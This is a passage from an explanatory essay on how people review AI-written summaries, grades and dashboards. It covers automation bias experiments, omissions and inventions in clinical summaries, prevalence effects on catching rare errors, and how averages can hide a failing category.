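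*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a stricter measure because pathology experts had to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. They could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and this error was impossible. The rate must have been higher among assessments where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, though it seems to have made the resulting errors larger. Here too, the experts might have switched as often after seeing a colleague's estimate.

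The choice of participants also affects the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, the participants were all experts doing a task like their own work. Many of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, and gave them decisions they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Someone who earns money by finishing many small jobs has a reason to accept the AI's suggestion and move on, and would probably do the same with a person's suggestion.

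### Separating the stated author from the text

To measure automation bias, an experimenter can give people the same text and tell half of them that an AI wrote it and half that a person did. Any difference in the errors they catch comes from the label. A hospital still can't learn from this whether its doctors will miss more errors in AI summaries than in colleagues' summaries, because the texts differ too. An AI may write more smoothly than a busy doctor, and prose quality can also affect how many errors readers catch. To answer both questions, the experimenter can present both the AI's text and the person's text under each label, which makes four groups. The following miss rates are invented.

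| | Readers believe an AI wrote it | Readers believe a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Text by an AI | 40% | 45% |
| Text by a person | 25% | 30% |

In this example, the AI label makes readers more careful. They miss 5 percentage points fewer errors in either text when they believe an AI wrote it. But they miss 15 points more errors in the AI's text than in the person's, whichever label it carries. A researcher who compared only the honestly labelled reports would find miss rates of 40% and 30%:

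difference between honestly labelled reports = effect of the label + effect of the text = −5 + 15 = 10 points

That researcher might conclude that people defer to machines and recommend hiding the label, which would make matters worse.

The design works only if both texts contain the same errors. Otherwise, the measured effect of the text will partly reflect that AIs and people make different mistakes, some of which are easier to spot. The experimenter has to count false alarms as well as misses. Readers also have to believe the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge comments with different stated authors, 87.4% of those told that a human had written the comments correctly reported this afterwards, as did 86.4% of those told that an AI had. Readers may be less likely to believe the label when a text labelled as a person's reads like a machine's.

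Researchers have more often varied only the label. Gaube and colleagues did this in the experiment mentioned earlier, where wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that humans wrote all the advice, so the experiment belongs in the lower row of the table.

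### Teachers and a wrong grade

A larger experiment did find a difference between the labels, but only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise that had supposedly been graded 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the grade. They also randomly varied the student's answers so that the grade was either too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. A list beside the exercise marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

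Each teacher then gave their own grade, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off in either version.

| Error in the suggested grade | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
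| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The estimates in the last column adjust for differences between teachers, such as age, subject and county. The paper's headline figure, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, comes from dividing the adjusted effect for harsh grades by the average under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so this result alone is weak evidence that the label is harmless there. However, Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together and found a significant difference between them.

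The researchers conclude that teachers let a harsh grade stand more often when it came from an AI. That may be right, but they measured distances between grades, not how many grades were left unchanged. An extra 0.3 points could mean that another 10% of teachers kept the 5 instead of correcting it to 8, but it could equally mean that many teachers raised the grade by slightly too little. The difference matters to a school because a student is worse off if one teacher in ten doesn't correct the grade at all than if every teacher falls slightly short.

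The experiment also allows a rough comparison of deference with anchoring. If the distances come entirely from teachers who stopped somewhere between the 5 and the fair grade, dividing them by 3 gives the weight that teachers put on the suggested grade. For harsh grades, this weight is 0.46 under the human label and 0.53 under the AI label. It should have been zero, because the list of answers was enough to determine the fair grade. Most of the pull toward the suggested grade therefore appeared under both labels, and the AI label added a little. These weights are probably too high, since no group of teachers graded the work without seeing a 5. Some teachers might have given the weak student more than a 2 anyway, out of kindness or to reward effort.

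Goulas and colleagues suggest that people defer more to an AI's harsh grades than to its lenient ones because they take harshness as a sign of competence. Teachers rated the grader on several qualities, and perceived ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. But this explanation fits poorly with the ratings themselves, because teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions. If teachers defer to ability, they should have deferred more to the human. The human's lead was smaller for harsh grades, which might explain a smaller preference for the human's grades but not a preference for the AI's. Teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have formed an opinion of the grader to fit the grade they had chosen.

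The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or called themselves good with technology. Some of these groups' estimates overlap with those for the other teachers, so the groups may not really differ. Still, the results give no reason to think that familiarity with technology protects people.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* doesn't mention in its title or opening sentence that the result was limited to harsh grades. This limit matters for AI-written evaluations, which are often too lenient. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5, Llama and Qwen all scored conference papers far higher than human reviewers did. A reviewer who reads such a score is like the teachers shown the lenient grade, for whom the AI label made no detectable difference.

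### Distrust that people state and deference that they show

Experiments that ask for opinions tend to find the opposite of automation bias. In *Label Over Logic?*, people trusted comments labelled as human-written more than those labelled as AI-written, and they trusted comments credited to both more than those credited to an AI alone. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with passages from German theses. Evaluators preferred passages labelled as human-written to identical passages labelled as AI-written, even when the label was false. Without labels, experts and laypeople had trouble telling AI texts from human ones and often rated the two about equally. These experiments come closer to the four-group design than most, but they measured how much people liked a text, not whether they found its errors.

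The same people can show both kinds of result. The Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let an AI grade and slightly inclined to think it unethical. They also rated the AI grader below the human one, yet they stayed closer to the AI's harsh grade than to the human's. People can distrust AI in general without deciding that a particular grade is wrong and replacing it. An organisation whose staff say they are sceptical of AI therefore has little assurance that they will correct its mistakes.

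Some professionals give an AI too little weight when they make decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions, which did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists put too little weight on the predictions. They also treated the AI's information as independent of their own, which should have led them to give it too much weight, but evidently not by enough to offset the first mistake. People often discount other people's advice too, so this is not necessarily aversion to machines, but it is good evidence that experts don't generally accept whatever an AI tells them.

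### Checking figures that an AI extracted

If the average effect of the label is small or changes direction, it is more useful to know when people accept an AI's errors and which people do. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A sentence above each table gave one value "according to the AI", and participants marked that value as correct or incorrect. The rules for what counted as correct were below the table on the same screen, so everyone had the source material. The researchers prepared the values by hand and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

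The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct. They also varied whether people who objected to a value had to type in the right one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus.

All the values carried the AI label and every group received suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more errors in a colleague's figures, or how well they would have extracted the figures without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as an example when discussing automation bias, but the experiment measures what makes people accept or reject an AI's suggestions, which is broader than automation bias.

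The kind of error mattered most. People caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as a number with two digits mixed up. They caught about 77% of the errors where the value was in the table but belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the rules to recognize.

The 31% probably doesn't reflect blind trust, because most participants also rejected a correct value from the AI. To recognise that this value, a figure for BlackBerry, was correct, people needed to know about two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% got it right, whereas people who simply deferred to the AI would have accepted it. Most participants probably did compare the values with the table but misunderstood what they saw, which led them to accept a wrong value in one case and reject a correct one in the other. A warning about AI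 errors or a different label would not correct that misunderstanding.

### Attitudes, early errors and bonuses

Some participants had answered questions a week earlier about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views objected more often. They caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also raised more false alarms. The difference remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did.

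This is the experiment's best evidence of something like automation bias, since it connects missed errors to what people think of machines, but it has several weaknesses. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had completed the survey. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so people who like AI may also be quick to accept anyone's figures. More than half of the scored values were wrong, which gave suspicious reviewers an advantage. The sceptics may have been better judges, or they may just have had a lower criterion for calling a value wrong, like Reviewer A in the earlier example. They might have been less accurate than the others on a report with few errors.

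Three wrong values at the start made people no more suspicious than three correct ones. This is surprising because older research found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it fail. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same rate of error. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm opinions of AI that three examples could not change, or may have judged each table afresh. Another possibility is that some people missed the early errors, since they apparently had to find them for themselves. Whatever the reason, reviewers do not automatically become more careful when the reports are worse.

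The bonus made no meaningful difference either. This is a weak test of whether incentives work, because the bonus was small and only one person in ten could win it. However, even a larger bonus would not have given participants knowledge of the rules for counting emissions.

### When an objection takes more work

People who had to type in the correct value after objecting objected less often than people who could just mark a value as wrong. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, they raised their criterion for objecting, as one would expect when objecting takes more effort.

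The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the simple comparison, people who had to supply a correction were right 68% of the time and the others 66%, a small but statistically significant difference. In the regression, which took the participants' characteristics into account, accuracy did not differ, though people who had to supply a correction still objected less and raised fewer false alarms. No version of the analysis shows that the extra work made people less accurate overall, so whether it did harm depends on how much worse it is to miss an error in an emissions figure than to recheck a correct one.

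The abstract of the 2025 preprint is more alarming than these results. It reports that requiring corrections reduced people's engagement and made them more inclined to accept wrong suggestions, and it attributes "dangerous overreliance" to people with favourable views of automation. It mentions neither the drop in false alarms nor the unchanged accuracy. The abstract of the published version, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, is more measured. It no longer mentions danger or reduced engagement, and it reports that people favourable to automation "more often accepted incorrect AI suggestions", which is close to what the researchers observed. It adds that the AI's early accuracy had no meaningful effect. But it still reports that people who had to type a correction accepted more wrong values, and it doesn't mention that they also rejected fewer correct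 ones. A reader of either abstract would think that the requirement made reviewers worse, when the regression shows mainly that it made them more reluctant to reject the AI's values.

### Whether AI reports have earned the trust

One could object that people who check AI reports less are often right to do so. In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer spends less time on drafts that contain fewer errors. If an AI writes better summaries than a tired colleague, it would be a mistake to be equally suspicious of both.

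Blinded comparisons, in which the judges do not know who wrote which text, give this objection some support. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), 21 emergency physicians compared one-sentence patient summaries written by GPT-4o with ones other physicians had written in the course of their work. The 99 pairs came from real emergency department visits. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI's summaries averaged 4.18 for accuracy, 3.69 for completeness and 3.88 for clinical usefulness, while the physicians' averaged 3.40, 3.25 and 3.21. The judges preferred the AI's summary in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties.

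The overall preference for the AI's summaries could be due to chance. Leaving out ties, the AI won 56.8% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval from 46.4% to 66.7%. The comparison may also have favored the AI, because the judges checked both summaries against the notes that the AI had been able to use. The physician who wrote the original summary had met the patient and might have included something true that was not in those notes, which a judge could mistake for an error. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases where the two summaries gave different reasons for the visit, but smaller discrepancies of this kind could remain. Still, the ratings give no reason to think that GPT-4o's summaries were worse overall, and newer models may well do better.

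Average ratings can hide the summaries that matter most to a reviewer. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study, compared 292 pairs and found no difference in total scores, though the AI's summaries were more concise and the physicians' were more complete. The judges also rated how far they trusted each summary. At least one of the two judges did not fully trust 43 of the AI's summaries, compared with 13 of the physicians', and the judges rejected 9 of those 43 outright. They did not know who had written each summary, so aversion to AI is an unlikely explanation. A reader who knew only the total scores would have no reason to treat the two sources differently.

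*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found a similar pattern in accounts of patients' hospital stays. Attending physicians compared edited versions of AI-written and physician-written accounts. The overall scores were level, and the AI's versions were more complete. However, the physicians' version was better at avoiding invented details in 52 of 200 evaluations, and the AI's version was better in 19. Most of the 52 differences were slight, but they are relevant because they remained after editing, and an editor's job includes catching invented details.

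The average quality of drafts is also a poor guide to how many errors remain after review. Suppose that in a hospital, colleagues' summaries contain 10 errors per 1,000 statements and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 2 remain. An AI's summaries contain only 5, but reviewers trust the AI and catch 40%, so 3 remain. The time reviewers save may justify the extra error, but judging that requires knowing how many errors they catch when a summary is labeled as an AI's and when it is labeled as a colleague's.

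Trust that an AI has earned can even justify a reviewer in doubting their own eyes. Imagine a reviewer who compares each statement with its source. They notice a conflict in 95% of the wrong statements, and in 1% of the correct ones they misread something and see a conflict that isn't there. If 5% of an author's statements are wrong, the probability that a statement is wrong when the reviewer sees a conflict is

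0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 83%

For an author who gets only 0.5% of statements wrong, the same calculation gives a 32% probability that a statement is wrong when it appears to conflict with the source. The reviewer is then more likely to have misread the source than to have found an error. That is a reason to look again, which usually takes a few seconds, rather than accept the statement. If a second look shows the same conflict, and the reviewer's errors on the two readings are independent, the probability that the statement is wrong rises to about 98%.

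The Greek teachers had this stronger kind of evidence. They had a list of the right answers and only had to count to four, so they were unlikely to make a mistake. However good they believed the AI was, its record didn't make a 5 the fair grade for that piece of work.

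## Selective attention in reading summaries and dashboards

Selective attention means examining some parts of a report or its source and passing over others. Both the AI that writes a summary and the person who reads it do this. An AI that summarises twelve notes about a patient may leave out the one that records a reaction to penicillin. Or it may mention the reaction in the ninth sentence, and the doctor may stop reading at the sixth. More careful reading would solve the second problem but not the first, because nothing in the summary would prompt the doctor to look for an omitted reaction.

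### What the AI leaves out

In the San Diego test, Kahl and colleagues collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times, confusing information 20 times and invented or wrong information only 5 times. Another 27 comments were about the tool's input limit, which sometimes restricted a summary to two notes. Newer models can read far more text, so that complaint should mostly disappear. But physicians also reported that summaries left out facts from notes the tool had read. One summary omitted a premenstrual disorder, although a doctor had changed the patient's medication because of it.

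These counts cover only the faults that physicians noticed, and omissions are harder to notice than inventions. The true ratio of omissions to inventions may therefore be higher than 46 to 5. But some of the 46 reported omissions may reflect different needs more than faults. The tool used one fixed prompt for everyone, but an emergency physician and a family doctor want different things from the same chart.

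*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* avoids part of this problem, because its reviewers compared each summary with the full note. Of 100 summaries by GPT-4, 47% left out something clinically relevant, 42% contained an invention and 10% contradicted the note. Inventions were nearly as common as omissions partly because the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses. These guesses accounted for 15 of the 48 inventions that the researchers categorised, and wouldn't occur in a hospital using intact notes.

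Inventions were most common in the care plan and among other events of the visit, while omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of the summaries left something out. A doctor who checks every line of the plan would catch many of the inventions but miss the absent examination findings. Most errors were minor, but an emergency physician judged that two of the omissions could have led to permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out a patient's eye pressure measurement.

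### Changed tone and emphasis

A summary can keep the main facts and still change the impression they give. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens in AI summaries of Amazon product reviews and of broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. They had GPT-4o-mini label each source text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted the framing as changed if the two labels differed.

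To measure emphasis, they divided each source into thirds and scored how similar in meaning each third was to the summary, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if the first third's score was more than 0.05 higher than the middle third's.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* reports that, on average, models changed the source's framing in 26.42% of summaries and favoured its opening in 10.12%. An earlier version of the paper gave 21.86% and 5.94%. The averages rose because the later version added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which averaged about 36% for changed framing and 18% for emphasis on the opening. The original four models did not get worse, and averaging all six gives exactly the later figures. Newer models therefore weren't automatically better, but all six are small or old by current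 standards, so the results may not hold for the models people use now.

The framing figure probably overstates how often a summary misleads. When Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements of 500 Amazon reviews with the customers' star ratings, it was right 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary are unrelated, it would report a change in about 15% of pairs whose tone was identical. Three of the original four models had rates between 14.5% and 16% on the Amazon reviews. Some of those changes are likely to be real, because GPT-4o-mini's mistakes are probably related: a review with mixed feelings could confuse it in the same way twice. But a rate of 15% on this measure is still weak evidence that summaries change the tone of reviews.

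A real change in framing is not always a distortion, either. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and low price, then complains about the storage and returns the tablet. The summary mentions the apps but gives more space to the faults and includes the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, which counts as a changed framing. A shopper who wanted to know the customer's final opinion could reasonably prefer the summary.

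The measure of emphasis has a similar weakness. When the researchers had Llama-3-8B summarise each third of a review separately and at about equal length, the share of summaries favouring the opening rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. If the measure captured only neglect of the middle, the share should have fallen. It probably rose because people often state the gist of a review at the start, so a good summary resembles the start wherever its content came from. Telling the model to cover every part of the text and not to change its tone did not help, and its framing rate went from 14.5% to 15.2%.

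### Whether a changed tone changes decisions

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* also tested whether people act on a summary's tone. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

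The paper's abstract reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants were choosing between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, the 52% is close to what would be expected from people with no preference, and the 84% is a share of choices between two options, which is easier to raise than actual spending.

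More importantly, the researchers used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. This was a sensible way to test whether such a change can affect people, but the change is rare. In the earlier version's figures, it occurred in about 4% of the Amazon summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3. If 4% of summaries raise purchases by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average increase is about 1.3 points, and the summaries that tone down praise might cancel that increase.

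AI summaries seem to affect real sales. Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, followed 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024 and compared changes in purchasing between products with and without AI review summaries. They concluded that the summaries increased purchases, especially of products with higher average ratings. This pattern could arise without any distortion, because a faithful summary of good reviews would also help sell a good product.

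None of this shows that AI selects worse than people do. Alessa and colleagues compared the summaries with the original reviews, and when a peer reviewer asked about human summaries, they agreed that their study could not answer the question. In the hospital comparisons described earlier, the physicians' summaries were more complete in the Dutch study, and the AI's were more complete in the study by Golchini and colleagues.

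### Approving a summary that is mostly right

A reader who has both the summary and the source can still give some sentences less attention than others. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked for signs of this in collections of summaries that researchers use to test error-detection software. Each summary has one human label, faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people instead label a summary faithful when most of it is right.

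To test this, they had five language models judge each sentence separately, scoring it 1 if it was supported and 0 if it wasn't. They then combined each summary's scores by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict definition, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary gets 0.67. If people apply the strict rule, their labels should follow the minimum more closely than the mean.

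In two of the four collections, the human labels followed the mean sentence score more closely than the minimum with all five models as judges. In the other two, they did so with three of the five. Model errors could explain this pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence lowers a summary's minimum to 0, which weakens its match with the human labels. A model that wrongly flags 10% of accurate sentences will flag at least one in 57% of accurate eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 492 sentences and calculated that the models' error rates were too low to produce the pattern on their own.

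They also looked for the errors directly. They called a summary suspicious if the human label was "faithful" but all five models had flagged a sentence in it. For up to 25 suspicious summaries per collection, an annotator then checked flagged sentences against the source.

| Collection | Approved summaries that were suspicious | Flagged sentences that the annotator confirmed as false |
|---|---|---|
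| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

If the confirmation rate for sentences also holds for whole summaries, about 31% of the approved summaries in AggreFact-Other contain a false sentence, compared with under 4% in DiverSumm and under 2% in AggreFact-CNN. This wide range suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the labels were made. The collections originally used different annotation schemes, some of them more detailed, and later researchers converted them all to a single yes or no. HaluEval is the least informative about readers because its builders took the faithful summaries from an existing news collection and had ChatGPT write the false ones. Its "faithful" label therefore doesn't mean that anyone compared the summary with the article and missed an error. Some of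 the confirmed errors in HaluEval were stray website text.

The table therefore supports the modest conclusion that people sometimes approve summaries containing errors that a sentence-level check would find. The reason is unclear, because an annotator who never noticed the false sentence would give the same label as one who noticed it but thought it too minor to condemn the whole summary. A clearer instruction would help the annotator who thought the error minor, but an annotator who missed it could follow even the clearest instruction and still approve the summary.

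### Looking straight at an error without noticing it

People can miss an object in plain view because they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be an early sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report seeing it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

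The radiologists had done nothing wrong by their own standards, because a gorilla isn't a medical finding. They were looking for small pale spots and found many of them. But a reviewer checking the numbers in a report may overlook a changed diagnosis in the same way. The experiment also shows that people can look at something without noticing it, so a record of what someone opened or looked at is weak evidence that they checked it. Nartker and colleagues found with their red line that some people who report seeing nothing have taken in more than they say, so the 83% who didn't report the gorilla may partly reflect reluctance to mention something so odd.

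Attention also declines with time. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half hour, and they had to press a key each time they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate hardly changed for the rest of the two-hour session.

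Mackworth's task is closer to the work of someone approving AI-written reports all afternoon than to that of a doctor reading one summary before seeing a patient. Miss rates alone don't show whether his watchers became less able to detect signals (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a higher criterion). A higher criterion isn't necessarily a failure of attention, because people who expect many signals and then find few have a reason to become more reluctant to report one.

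The effect of rarity is clearer when experimenters vary it directly. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a tool among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, 16% when 10% of the screens did, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%.

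When an AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers find it harder to catch them. If a hospital replaces an error-prone drafting tool with a better one, its doctors will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The same should happen with a very reliable human author.

### Why a sensible reviewer objects less when errors are rare

Part of the prevalence effect is what a rational reviewer would do. Suppose a share p of the statements in a report is wrong. Missing an error costs M, and a false alarm costs A. As before, suspicion x follows a bell curve centred on 0 for correct statements and on d' for wrong ones. Dividing the height of the second curve by the height of the first shows how much more typical that degree of suspicion is of a wrong statement:

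ℓ(x) = exp(d'x − d'²/2)

The odds that the statement is wrong are this ratio multiplied by the odds before reading it, p/(1 − p). The reviewer should object when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of objecting:

p × ℓ(x) × M > (1 − p) × A

Rearranging gives

ℓ(x) > [(1 − p)/p] × [A/M]

The right-hand side grows as errors become rarer. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold, and subtracting the halfway point d'/2 from it gives the best criterion:

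c = ln( [(1 − p)/p] × [A/M] ) / d'

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and half of the statements are wrong, the expression in brackets is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the reviewer should lean neither way. If 5% of the statements are wrong, there are 19 correct statements for each wrong one, so the reviewer should be reluctant to object unless a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% are wrong, a miss has to be at least 99 times as bad.

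The following figures apply the formula to a reviewer with a d' of 2.12, the sensitivity of Reviewer A in the earlier example.

| Statements that are wrong | Best c, equal costs | Errors missed | Best c, a miss costs 20 times as much | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 14% | −1.41 | under 1% |
| 5% | 1.39 | 63% | −0.02 | 14% |
| 1% | 2.17 | 87% | 0.75 | 38% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. Someone who misses 87% of the errors in a report may be using the best strategy if a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, though it is hard to think of a medical record for which they are.

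Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. In the earlier report, with 50 wrong statements out of 1,000, the reviewer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad lets through 31 errors. If only 10 statements were wrong, that reviewer would let through about 9. For the reviewer who considers misses worse, the number falls from 7 to 4. An organisation that tracks only the share of errors caught could conclude that its reviewers had become careless when in fact the reports had improved.

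The screening radiologists moved their thresholds less than this formula recommends. If the rise in misses from 12% to 30% came entirely from a change of threshold, the threshold moved by about 0.65 standard deviations. For a reader with a d' of 2.12, the formula recommends a shift of 2.17 standard deviations when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, assuming the harm from each type of error stays the same. That harm probably did change, because a missed cancer can kill someone in the clinic but not in a test session. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think that the radiologists became too reluctant to report cancer.

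However, the formula justifies missing an error only if the reviewer uses the right value of p for that statement, and errors aren't spread evenly. GPT-4's fabrications in the emergency summaries were concentrated in the care plan and the miscellaneous events, so a doctor should object more readily there than in the patient's medical history. A reviewer who knows only that errors are rare overall will apply the same threshold everywhere, which will be too high in the sections where errors are more common.

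It also assumes that the reviewer has examined the statement, which a person who expects no errors may never do. In Lijo's model, skipping that examination can also be sensible if the expected loss is small enough. The formula gives no guidance on omissions, because a missing sentence arouses no suspicion.

### Order, colour and default views on dashboards

A dashboard directs attention so that readers don't have to go through every record behind a chart. Its designer, or an AI that writes and arranges its contents, decides what comes at the top, which figures are red and what a reader must click to see. These choices help if they lead readers to the likely problems. The following studies tested the effect of changing the presentation without changing the underlying information. None of them used an AI-written dashboard, so applying their results to one requires judgement.

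Even experts pay more attention to the first item in a list. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, used to send its subscribers a weekly email listing new economics papers in an order unrelated to their quality. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that readers were about 30% more likely to view and download the paper at the top, and other economists were about 30% more likely to cite it over the next two years. This happened even though the list was short and readers had reason to look for the papers most relevant to their own work. A reviewer who receives a list of forty findings from an AI will probably examine the top ones most closely. That is reasonable if the AI ranks them well, but if it wrongly puts a serious finding thirtieth, the reviewer is more likely to overlook it.

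Colour can affect whether people find a problem. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin, Gajos and colleagues, 2011), medical students looked for places in heart arteries where blood flow puts too little stress on the wall, a warning sign of disease. They found 62% of these places in flat diagrams with rainbow colours, and 91% when the same diagrams used a scale from black to red. A rainbow scale has bright bands in the middle, which can draw the eye to unremarkable values. Dashboards more often use green, amber and red, which can make small differences look important. If green starts at 90%, a category at 90.1% looks safe and one at 89.9% looks like a problem, although the difference may be noise.

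A default view can affect what people choose even when the alternative is a click away. Patel, Day and colleagues (2014) studied a change to the prescribing software of some American clinics. The software had listed brand-name and generic drugs together, but after the change it showed only generics at first, though doctors could still bring up the brands. The share of prescriptions written for generics rose by about 5 percentage points more in these clinics than in clinics without the change. The researchers did not assign the clinics at random, so something else might have contributed. The doctors also knew the brands existed, whereas a reviewer whose dashboard opens on an overall score may not know that there is a breakdown on another tab.

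People also respond to a composite score more than to the figures that produced it. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, studied the college rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. When the magazine printed a college's rank, moving up one place increased applications by about 1%. When it listed colleges alphabetically, with data on their quality and the method for calculating the ranks, a college's underlying rank had no effect on applications, so apparently few readers calculated the ranks themselves.

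### An average that hides a failure

Suppose an AI extracts details from patients' records, and a dashboard reports that it was right in 96% of 1,000 test records. Fifty of the records test whether it can find drug allergies, and it gets only 20 of those right, which is 40%. It gets 940 of the other 950 right, or 98.9%. The overall score is

(20 + 940) / 1,000 = 96%

Thirty of the 40 mistakes are in allergy records, where a reader who assumes that the 96% accuracy applies everywhere would expect two. Opening some records at random helps but is unreliable, because someone who opens 20 has a 36% chance of seeing no allergy records.

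An average can hide worse failures in a small category than in a large one. If a category makes up a share w of the records and the overall score is 96%, the category's own score must be at least 1 − 0.04/w. A category with half of the records must score at least 92%, but one with 5% of the records could score as low as 20%, and one with 4% could fail every time. The rare categories are often the ones that matter most, because evaluators write a separate test for a category such as allergies when a mistake about it could hurt someone.

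Giving each category equal weight helps a little. If there are ten categories and the other nine all score 98.9%, the average drops from 96% to 93%. A reader might notice the drop but would still not know which category had failed.

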